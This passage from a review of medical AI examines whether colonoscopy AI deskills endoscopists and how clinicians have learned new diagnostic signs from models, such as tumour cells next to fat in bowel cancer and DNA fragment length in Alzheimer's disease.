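The patients may also have differed between the two periods. Those examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex, but age was adjusted for only as under 60 or 60 and over. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

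Assigning AI by date did stop endoscopists from choosing to use it for the patients most likely to have adenomas. But this only makes the two groups in the second period comparable with each other, and the main result compares the group examined without AI to patients examined before AI was introduced.

The detection rate with AI on is another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points. If their patients and skill had not changed, the Polish endoscopists should have reached about 36% with AI. They reached only 25.3%, less than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit, because using AI with some patients may have made the doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy with others. That would fit the figures if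 AI adds little for doctors whose skills are intact, but so would a change in patients or workload that lowered detection for everyone.

The decline was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the total decline. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women's skills more. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest declines, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck.

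Data from similar clinics that didn't introduce AI could have settled much of this. If their detection rates had also fallen in early 2022, the cause would probably have been something other than AI.

#### The critics and the reply

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the study's findings were less alarming than they seemed. They call the process "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when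 the tool is absent or wrong.

Skill reallocation is plausible, but the Polish data show no compensating benefit. The endoscopists did not find more adenomas with the program on than they had before it was introduced, as would be expected if they had become better at exposing the bowel.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed out that the study didn't count sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also agreed with a third critic, Kyle Lam, that the effect on less experienced endoscopists needs study. They described their work as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive, and called for carefully controlled trials.

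### Studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
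|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided detection had measurably changed. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

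The less experienced endoscopists did their last unaided colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first. They should have improved with practice in that time, so an unchanged rate could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

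The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Polish decline was in detection of adenomas of any size, whereas the Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm and could have missed a decline in finding those. The Polish endoscopists were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed.

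*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), the longest study, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without. The investigators kept a running score of detection to see whether it was improving or declining. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived continued to improve in colonoscopies without it, while the others neither improved nor declined.

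The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) overstates this result by calling it the first robust evidence that AI doesn't deskill endoscopists. Three years of extra experience could have offset a loss of skill, and the study had no group that never used AI. The study team also included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists; all 19 were highly experienced. In his *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura accepts that the effects of using AI are difficult to separate from skills learned through it.

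Changes in unaided skill are unusually easy to study in colonoscopy because clinics routinely record how often doctors find adenomas. But if a radiologist reads every film with AI, there are no unaided readings to compare. The experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice on mammograms or wrong LLM diagnoses measured reliance while clinicians were using AI, so they don't show how those clinicians would do without it months later. Of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review, only the Polish one measured whether clinicians had kept their skills.

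### Doctors who train with AI

In another Polish study, doctors who had trained with AI later did better without it than those who had trained conventionally. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three endoscopists who had learned with a polyp-marking program and three who had learned without one. All had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training. Over the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did without AI after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%.

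Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught trainees to examine the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors did spend about a minute longer withdrawing the instrument, although these times were missing for 38% of patients. But the study included only six doctors and did not randomly assign them to AI or conventional training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a five-point gap between two groups of three could easily reflect who was in each group.

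By contrast, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial outside medicine, in which the AI company Anthropic had 52 software engineers do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code.

The difference may lie in how much work the tool leaves for the learner. A coding assistant can do the whole task, while a polyp detector marks a spot and the trainee still has to move the camera, judge the spot and remove the polyp. She also sees immediately what she might have overlooked. If this explanation is right, a chatbot that supplies a finished diagnosis could do more harm to trainees' skills than a polyp detector, unless it is designed to make them work out the answer themselves.

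### Why unaided performance might decline

Skills fade without practice. Lenharo describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. But lack of practice is a poor explanation for the Polish result. The endoscopists did more colonoscopies overall in the second period than in the first, and they still did 648 without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

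AI may also change how doctors search for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, and more often mistook normal bowel lining for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that endoscopists wait for the program's marks instead of searching. A doctor who gets used to waiting might search less systematically without AI, though we can't tell from the experiment whether the habit lasts.

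A third possibility, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that continuous exposure to AI makes clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it. The Polish endoscopists could see when the program was off, so they can't have been expecting it to catch what they missed. If they did try less hard, either their habits carried over from the days with AI, or an examination without it seemed second-rate to them.

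The Polish endoscopists averaged only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies each in the period analysed. It seems unlikely that so few could erase an ability built up over thousands, so if AI caused the decline, a change in attention or effort is the more plausible reason. Lost effort would also be easier to restore than lost ability. Investigators could test this explanation by telling endoscopists that their unaided detection was about to be measured. A quick recovery in the detection rate would show that they still had the ability.

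### When is losing a skill harmless?

Lenharo reports a survey of American health workers, published in June 2026, in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey did not measure whether their skills had declined.

Some health leaders think losing unaided skill may not matter. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at The MetroHealth System in Ohio, who used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, the technology has improved enough for surgeons to deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Eric Poon of Duke Health, speaking at the same event, was more concerned. He said that "when the AI is not there, everybody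 is uncomfortable".

Chehade's example suggests that a skill can lapse safely only if the new tool is available whenever the old skill would have been needed. A surgeon can't begin a robotic operation without the robot, but a colonoscopy can go ahead when the polyp detector is broken or switched off. Suppose an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28% of patients unaided and 34% with AI, and regular use lowers her unaided rate to 22%. Her overall rate will still rise if she has AI for more than half of her patients, but the patients she examines without it will be worse off than before.

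She also has to be able to tell when the tool has failed. A surgeon usually notices bleeding, but an endoscopist gets no signal when the program misses a polyp, and the patient may not find out for years.

Finally, losing a skill is harmless only if clinicians don't need it to check the tool. Suppose a program marks 90 of 100 polyps and the endoscopist finds seven of the other ten herself. If her skill declines and she finds only four of those ten, the number of missed polyps doubles from three to six, even though the program still marks 90. She may find far more polyps with the program than she could have found alone, so using it would be worthwhile, but her loss of skill would still be harmful.

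Van de Sande and colleagues compare clinical AI to calculators, which come closer to meeting all of these conditions. A doctor who can no longer do long division can still notice that a calculated dose is ten times too high. She needs only a rough sense of the right dose, which is easier to keep than the ability to calculate it by hand.

More accurate AI would weaken the case for preserving some skills. If clinicians already overturn as many right AI answers as they correct wrong ones, losing the ability to check will reduce accuracy only slightly on average. The remaining dangers are breakdowns, and errors that affect many patients at once. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) warned that a biased AI could make its mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised". The change in Chehade's example also took 15 to 20 years to work out, and until the technology improved, some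 patients with complications still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Hospitals have begun adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). It will be unclear whether such reviews protect skills until someone measures how well the trainees perform without AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

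Van de Sande's group recommends regular sessions with AI switched off, as do Levartovsky and Kopylov. The Polish clinics had, in effect, already tried this, because the program was off for nearly half of the colonoscopies in the trial. If the decline there was real deskilling, unaided practice alone didn't prevent it. Sessions with feedback on missed polyps might work better than just turning the program off.

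Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This would reveal a decline that a combined average could hide, but one clinician's results would take a long time to become reliable. To have an 80% chance of detecting one endoscopist's fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and 800 from after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each in the three months before AI. At that rate, 800 would take almost five years, so tracking a whole clinic is more realistic.

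A hospital could test individual doctors faster with stored videos that contain known polyps. The test would show what a doctor can find when she knows she is being tested, but it could miss a decline in her effort on an ordinary day. The hospital would therefore have to use it alongside the clinic's own detection rates.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori suggest psychological nudges, citing the experiment in which people who knew about a detection aid's drawbacks relied on it less. That experiment measured people's performance with the aid, so it is not direct evidence that nudges preserve unaided skill.

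The colonoscopy studies give little support for keeping AI away from trainees as a precaution. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority access to AI because they benefited most while using it. A better test would randomly assign trainees to start with AI or to receive it only after several hundred unaided colonoscopies, then compare how well both groups find polyps without it. For practising endoscopists, Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work through periods with and without AI in random order.

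## Can clinicians learn new medical facts from what an AI has found?

Yes, but confirmed examples are rare. The best-supported one comes from bowel cancer, where pathologists studied a model that predicts survival and picked out a pattern of tumour cells lying next to fat. Patients whose tumours show this pattern tend to die sooner, and pathologists can find it without the model. Other models have led doctors to signs they knew about but weren't using, or to possible new signs that still need testing. Some have only revealed quirks in how hospitals collect images.

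### From a prediction to a sign

Suppose a study confirms that the radiologist's program can predict cancer from chest X-rays where she sees no nodule. She now knows that the films contain something useful, but not what it is. Turning this into medical knowledge takes four steps:

1. A model predicts something that experts can't see or often get wrong, and it does so for patients who weren't in its training data.
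2. Investigators use a heat map, groups of similar images or altered images to find out what the prediction depends on.
3. Clinicians look at the pattern and describe it in words, such as "hazy patches beside the large airways".
4. People who have learned the description look for the pattern in new patients, without the model, and investigators check whether it predicts the disease.

Clinicians can learn a medical fact from an AI explanation even if it misrepresents how the network reached its output. If the hazy patches highlighted on a heat map predict cancer in new patients, the radiologist has learned something true about lungs, even if the network used something else. She may learn nothing about disease from a faithful map if it shows only that the network relies on a ward label.

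### Sun-damaged skin around a growth

Actinic keratoses are growths caused by sunlight that can progress to skin cancer. An earlier comparison had found AI much better than human experts at recognising the pigmented ones. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tried to find out why.

Researchers made heat maps for a network that sorts pigmented growths into seven types. For each image, they divided the map's average brightness on the surrounding skin by its average brightness on the growth. This ratio averaged 0.48 when the network predicted actinic keratosis and 0.32 when it predicted anything else. Sunlight also damages the skin around actinic keratoses, so the background could contain a real clue. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler suggest in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* that people miss this clue because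 they concentrate on the growth and ignore whatever seems irrelevant.

To test the idea, researchers gave fourth-year medical students a 30-minute introduction to skin images and asked them to diagnose 25 growths. The lecturer then told the students to look for sun damage in the skin around actinic keratoses, and the students repeated the test. Among the 189 students analysed, correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and accuracy across all seven types of growth rose from 55.2% to 59.1%.

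The students took the test twice, and no group repeated it without the clue, so some of the gain could have come from practice. But practice should have helped with every type of growth. Six of the 25 images showed actinic keratoses, and a gain of 14.8 points on those six adds about 3.6 points to the overall score. That is nearly the whole improvement, which suggests that the clue was responsible. It also suggests that students didn't start calling everything an actinic keratosis, since that would have lowered their scores on the other 19 images.

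The clue was already a known medical fact. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler had written in *The HAM10000 dataset* (2018), which describes the images used to train the network, that severe sun damage usually surrounds these growths. They noted that Bowen's disease, which the network puts in the same category, is an exception because it can come from a virus instead of sunlight. The heat maps helped by showing that the clue was worth teaching to beginners. The experiment used photographs of real patients, but it doesn't show whether students would remember the clue a month later or whether experienced dermatologists would benefit from it in a clinic.

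### Tumour cells next to fat

Some patients with stage II bowel cancer, which hasn't reached the lymph nodes, benefit from chemotherapy after surgery. Doctors have trouble identifying them, and giving chemotherapy to everyone would harm many people it wouldn't help. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used ordinary microscope slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III cancer to develop a model that estimates the risk of dying from the disease. One program located the tumour on each slide. Another learned to predict the risk without the researchers specifying which features of the tissue mattered.

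They tested the model on 1,239 other patients from the same years and 738 from later years, all from the same centre in Graz, Austria. Its AUC for death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 in the earlier group and 0.69 in the later one. The model was only moderately accurate, but it added information beyond nine things doctors already record, including the patient's age and how far the tumour has spread. Among stage II patients in the later group, five-year survival was 57% for those classed as high risk and 86% for those classed as low risk.

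#### Finding and naming the pattern

Features that pathologists already record explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores. To find out what explained the rest, Wulczyn and colleagues used an image-similarity program to sort small patches of tissue into 200 groups. Together, the amounts of each group on a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation. Three pathologists then looked at samples from the ten most informative groups and described what they saw.

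One group of patches showed small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells mixed with fat, which Wulczyn and colleagues called the tumour adipose feature (TAF). These patches had an average risk score of 2.76, while no other group averaged more than 0.97. Patches where the tumour had invaded small blood or lymph vessels, which pathologists already consider a bad sign, averaged 1.03.

The amount of TAF on a patient's slides predicted death almost as well as the full model did, with AUCs of 0.66 in the earlier group and 0.68 in the later one. So one feature that a person can describe in a sentence seems to provide most of the model's predictive power.

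Wulczyn and colleagues found that TAF still predicted survival among patients whose tumours had all reached the same recorded depth (T3, which means through the muscle but not to the outer surface). They checked this because much of the fat lies outside the muscle of the bowel wall, so a tumour that touches fat may simply have grown deep, and doctors already measure depth.

The researchers also tested whether people could recognise TAF. Two pathologists and three people without pathology training each judged 200 patches, and their accuracy ranged from 87% to 95.5%. But recognising TAF in a small patch is easier than searching a whole slide for it and deciding how much there is.

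#### Testing the pattern without the model

According to Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023), the next question was whether pathologists could learn to score the feature themselves. In a study published that year, two pathologists scored TAF in patients with colon cancer. They found it in 120 tumours, 63 of which had widespread TAF. After adjustment for tumour stage, patients with any TAF had a death rate 55% higher than patients without it (95% confidence interval 7% to 125%). For widespread TAF, the rate was 87% higher (23% to 185%). The pathologists agreed 90% of the time on whether TAF was widespread.

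This completes all four steps. Later work also makes it less likely that TAF was peculiar to one model or hospital. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* examined more than 4,000 patients from four international groups and found that tumours in direct contact with fat cells were more common in patients a model had rated as high risk. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used another model to predict whether bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The image group most strongly linked to spread contained fat and inflammatory cells, but fewer tumour cells than TAF.

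Pathologists had also found much the same thing by eye. They call it SARIFA, an area at the tumour's edge where cancer cells directly touch fat cells. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) brought the two lines of research together in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. According to the meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a systematic comparison found that TAF and SARIFA overlap substantially. The discovery therefore didn't strictly need AI, but it is more convincing because two such different methods led to it.

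TAF has been confirmed as a sign of worse survival only in retrospective studies, including every study in the meta-analysis. These studies look back at patients whose treatment is already over. Patients whose tumours looked more dangerous may have received different treatment, which would affect how long they lived. It would take a trial to show whether patients live longer when doctors use TAF to decide who gets chemotherapy.

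The reason for the link is also unknown. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that fat cells may help the tumour, as they seem to in some other cancers, or that the fat may reflect obesity or inflammatory bowel disease. TAF might also just be how a tumour with a ragged, invasive edge sometimes looks. A doctor can use a sign without knowing its cause, but the cause matters for treatment. A drug that blocks fat cells might work if they help the tumour grow, but it would do nothing if TAF only marks a ragged edge.

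### Altering an image until the prediction changes

A heat map can highlight a blood vessel, but it can't show whether the network responded to the vessel's width, colour or shape. Counterfactual images can separate these possibilities by changing one property at a time. If widening the vessels in a picture raises the predicted probability of smoking and darkening them doesn't change it, the network is responding to their width rather than their colour.

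In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) built a system to find which image features affect a classifier's predictions. They began with a classifier that performed well (an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more), because explaining mostly wrong predictions would be of little use. They then trained an image generator to produce realistic copies of the medical images that the classifier would label the same way as the originals. The generator has thousands of internal settings, which control features such as brightness and vessel width. A program turned each setting up and down, recorded how the prediction changed, and kept the settings with the largest effect across many images.

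A panel then looked at pairs of images with each property increased and decreased. It included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a specialist in the type of image. These are some of its conclusions:

| Model's prediction | Change that raised its probability | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker, from the retina | Wider veins | Known effect of smoking |
| High blood pressure, from the retina | Narrower small arteries | Known effect |
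| Low haemoglobin, from the outer eye | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign of anaemia |
| Low haemoglobin, from the outer eye | Thicker eyeliner | Eyeliner is a proxy for being a woman |
| Poor blood sugar control, from the outer eye | A thinner pale ring around the cornea | Result of which patients were in the data |
| Poor blood sugar control, from the outer eye | Paler eyelid edges | Possibly new, perhaps from diseased oil glands |
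| Abnormal chest X-ray | A change in exposure | Sicker patients have X-rays in bed, with portable machines |

(Lang and colleagues contradict themselves on whether over- or underexposed X-rays raised the probability of an abnormality.)

The method can find real signs, since some of those it found were already known. The system was not given the fact that smoking widens veins in the retina, yet the panel could see the effect at once. Other results can be hard to interpret. The pale ring lowered the probability of poor blood sugar control. It should have raised it, because the ring is more common in older people, whose blood sugar also tends to be higher. The panel noticed that the images came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were probably unusually healthy.

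Paler eyelid edges are the most interesting candidate in the table. Disease of the oil glands in the eyelids is more common in people with diabetes, so the link is plausible. But Lang and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, didn't test it on new patients, and say it would not justify screening people for diabetes by looking at their eyelids. For some other properties, the experts could see the change in the images but couldn't describe or explain it, so the route stopped at the third step.

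Later image generators can produce more realistic pictures. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* used diffusion models, the technology behind many AI art programs, to make images of healthy retinas look diseased and vice versa. This should make the changes easier to see and name, but they may still reflect a shortcut the AI uses rather than a sign of disease.

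#### The same idea outside medicine

Economists have proposed a similar procedure for studying human behaviour. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) applied it to judges' decisions about which defendants to jail. An algorithm that received only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions. People then interacted with the algorithm to form hypotheses about which facial features had influenced the judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that scientists follow strict rules when testing hypotheses but rely largely on intuition to find them, and that a procedure like theirs could work with any large, complex dataset.

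Their algorithm predicts what judges do, so a pattern it finds may reflect judges' prejudices rather than facts about defendants. Similarly, a model that learns from radiologists' opinions can reveal what radiologists respond to, including their mistakes. To discover something about disease that radiologists don't know, it is better to train the model on something they don't decide, such as a biopsy result, a blood test or a death. Wulczyn's model learned from deaths, which is one reason it could help identify a feature that pathologists weren't routinely recording.

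### The sex of a retina

Ophthalmologists aren't trained to tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, but AI models can do it well. This has no obvious clinical use, since doctors already know the patient's sex. But it suggests that men's and women's retinas differ in some way that nobody has described.

Lang and colleagues looked for differences between men and women in eye photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found that more visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the predicted probability that the person was male. Earlier research on the choroid had suggested the opposite. The panel thought the pattern might come from the particular people in the dataset, for example if short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women.

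Elsewhere in the same paper, Lang and colleagues describe more pigment in the retina and choroid as a sign of "female", and say this adds to evidence that the choroid differs between the sexes. Both findings may well reflect one pattern, because pigment hides the vessels behind it. If so, they treat the same result as conflicting with earlier research in one place and supporting it in another.

Either way, the proposal reached only the third step. Investigators could take it further by teaching people to judge how visible the vessels are, then having them guess the sex of new patients matched for short-sightedness and pigmentation. If the guesses were no better than chance, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete, even though the model's predictions were accurate.

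### Telling a shortcut from a sign

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a model's data for reasons unrelated to the disease itself. The eyeliner result shows how one arises. Suppose that 20% of women and 5% of men in a clinic have low haemoglobin, and that 60% of the women and none of the men wear eyeliner:

| Group | People | With low haemoglobin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
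| Everyone with eyeliner | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Everyone without eyeliner | 700 | 65 | 9% |
| Women without eyeliner | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Men without eyeliner | 500 | 25 | 5% |

Eyeliner seems to double the risk, but it makes no difference among women. Comparing people of the same sex shows that eyeliner was a shortcut for sex. Wulczyn and colleagues similarly compared tumours of equal depth, and TAF was still linked to outcome. This method can test only explanations that someone has thought of and recorded. Lang and colleagues therefore included social scientists on the panel, since they may think of explanations that doctors and engineers would miss.

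Another test is whether the pattern holds at a different hospital. A real sign should usually hold there, although it may be less common, while a shortcut should often fail because eyeliner habits, X-ray machines and referral rules vary from place to place. The later patients in Wulczyn's study came from the same centre as the earlier ones, so they tested this only in part, and the four international groups were a harder test.

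Investigators can also test a suspected shortcut by removing it. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for X-rays from portable and standard machines, or asking patients to remove their make-up before a photograph. If the model then becomes much less accurate, it probably depended on the shortcut.

A plausible medical explanation is much weaker evidence, because experts can usually think of one. Lang and colleagues also studied a model that predicts from a chest X-ray whether a patient is Black. A higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. Collarbones look higher on X-rays taken in bed, and Black patients in the United States are in hospital more often, so the panel would have expected the opposite. Differences in bone density, which can affect posture, also suggested the opposite. The panel then pointed out that this dataset had relatively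 more white patients among the X-rays taken in bed, which could explain the result. If a higher collarbone had raised the probability, the panel's original explanation would have sounded convincing, and the panel might not have looked further.

A pattern's location in the image doesn't settle the question either. A network that relies on the background is often using a shortcut, but Tschandl's students needed to look at the background. Conversely, one of the ten informative groups in Wulczyn's study came from inside the tumour region but consisted of out-of-focus tissue. Blurred patches were linked to lower risk scores, though a badly focused slide seems unlikely to help a patient live longer.

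Some shortcuts are informative. Patients X-rayed in bed with a portable machine are sicker on average, so a model that detects the machine will often be right. But the radiologist already knows that the patient is in bed, so the prediction adds little.

### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Tools for inspecting models have improved since these image studies, and researchers now use them on data that no clinician could read by eye. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described work with Prima Mente, which developed an AI model called Pleiades. Pleiades processes fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. It can detect Alzheimer's disease when another network combines the fragments from each patient.

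The researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, chemical tags on DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. They checked this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into components people can examine one at a time. They then calculated how much each component contributed to the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine correlated closely with the length of the DNA fragments.

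The length of a DNA fragment could carry information about disease because DNA in a cell is wrapped around protein spools and tends to break between them. A typical fragment is therefore about 167 letters long. Unusually short fragments suggest that the DNA was packed or broken down differently. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to look for early tumours, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically tried this for Alzheimer's.

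The next step was to build a much simpler test. The investigators calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, giving 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They developed the test on 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tried it on 25 people from another study:

| Information used | AUC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
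|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5. Fragment length did better, but it could be anything from barely useful to excellent. Goodfire says that fragment length generalises better than the older markers, and the averages suggest this. However, the confidence intervals overlap too much for data from 25 people to establish it.

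The investigators also tried the final test on people with and without Parkinson's disease, where its AUC was 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the test might distinguish Alzheimer's from other brain diseases. The result may instead mean that the test doesn't work on blood samples from that source, whatever the disease. Including some Alzheimer's patients in the same dataset would have shown which explanation was right.

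Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, the DNA might break down differently. The second group of 25 people makes this explanation less likely, because both studies would need to have the same difference in handling, but doesn't rule it out. The marker is a promising candidate that larger studies still have to confirm in patients. Goodfire says these studies are under way.

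If they succeed, doctors would learn this fact differently from the others. A pathologist can see fat beside a tumour, and a student can see sun-damaged skin, but nobody can see the length of a DNA fragment in a tube of blood. A laboratory would have to measure it and put 11 numbers into a formula. The formula is still far easier to check than Pleiades, which has seven billion adjustable values, and another laboratory could repeat the measurement without using the model.
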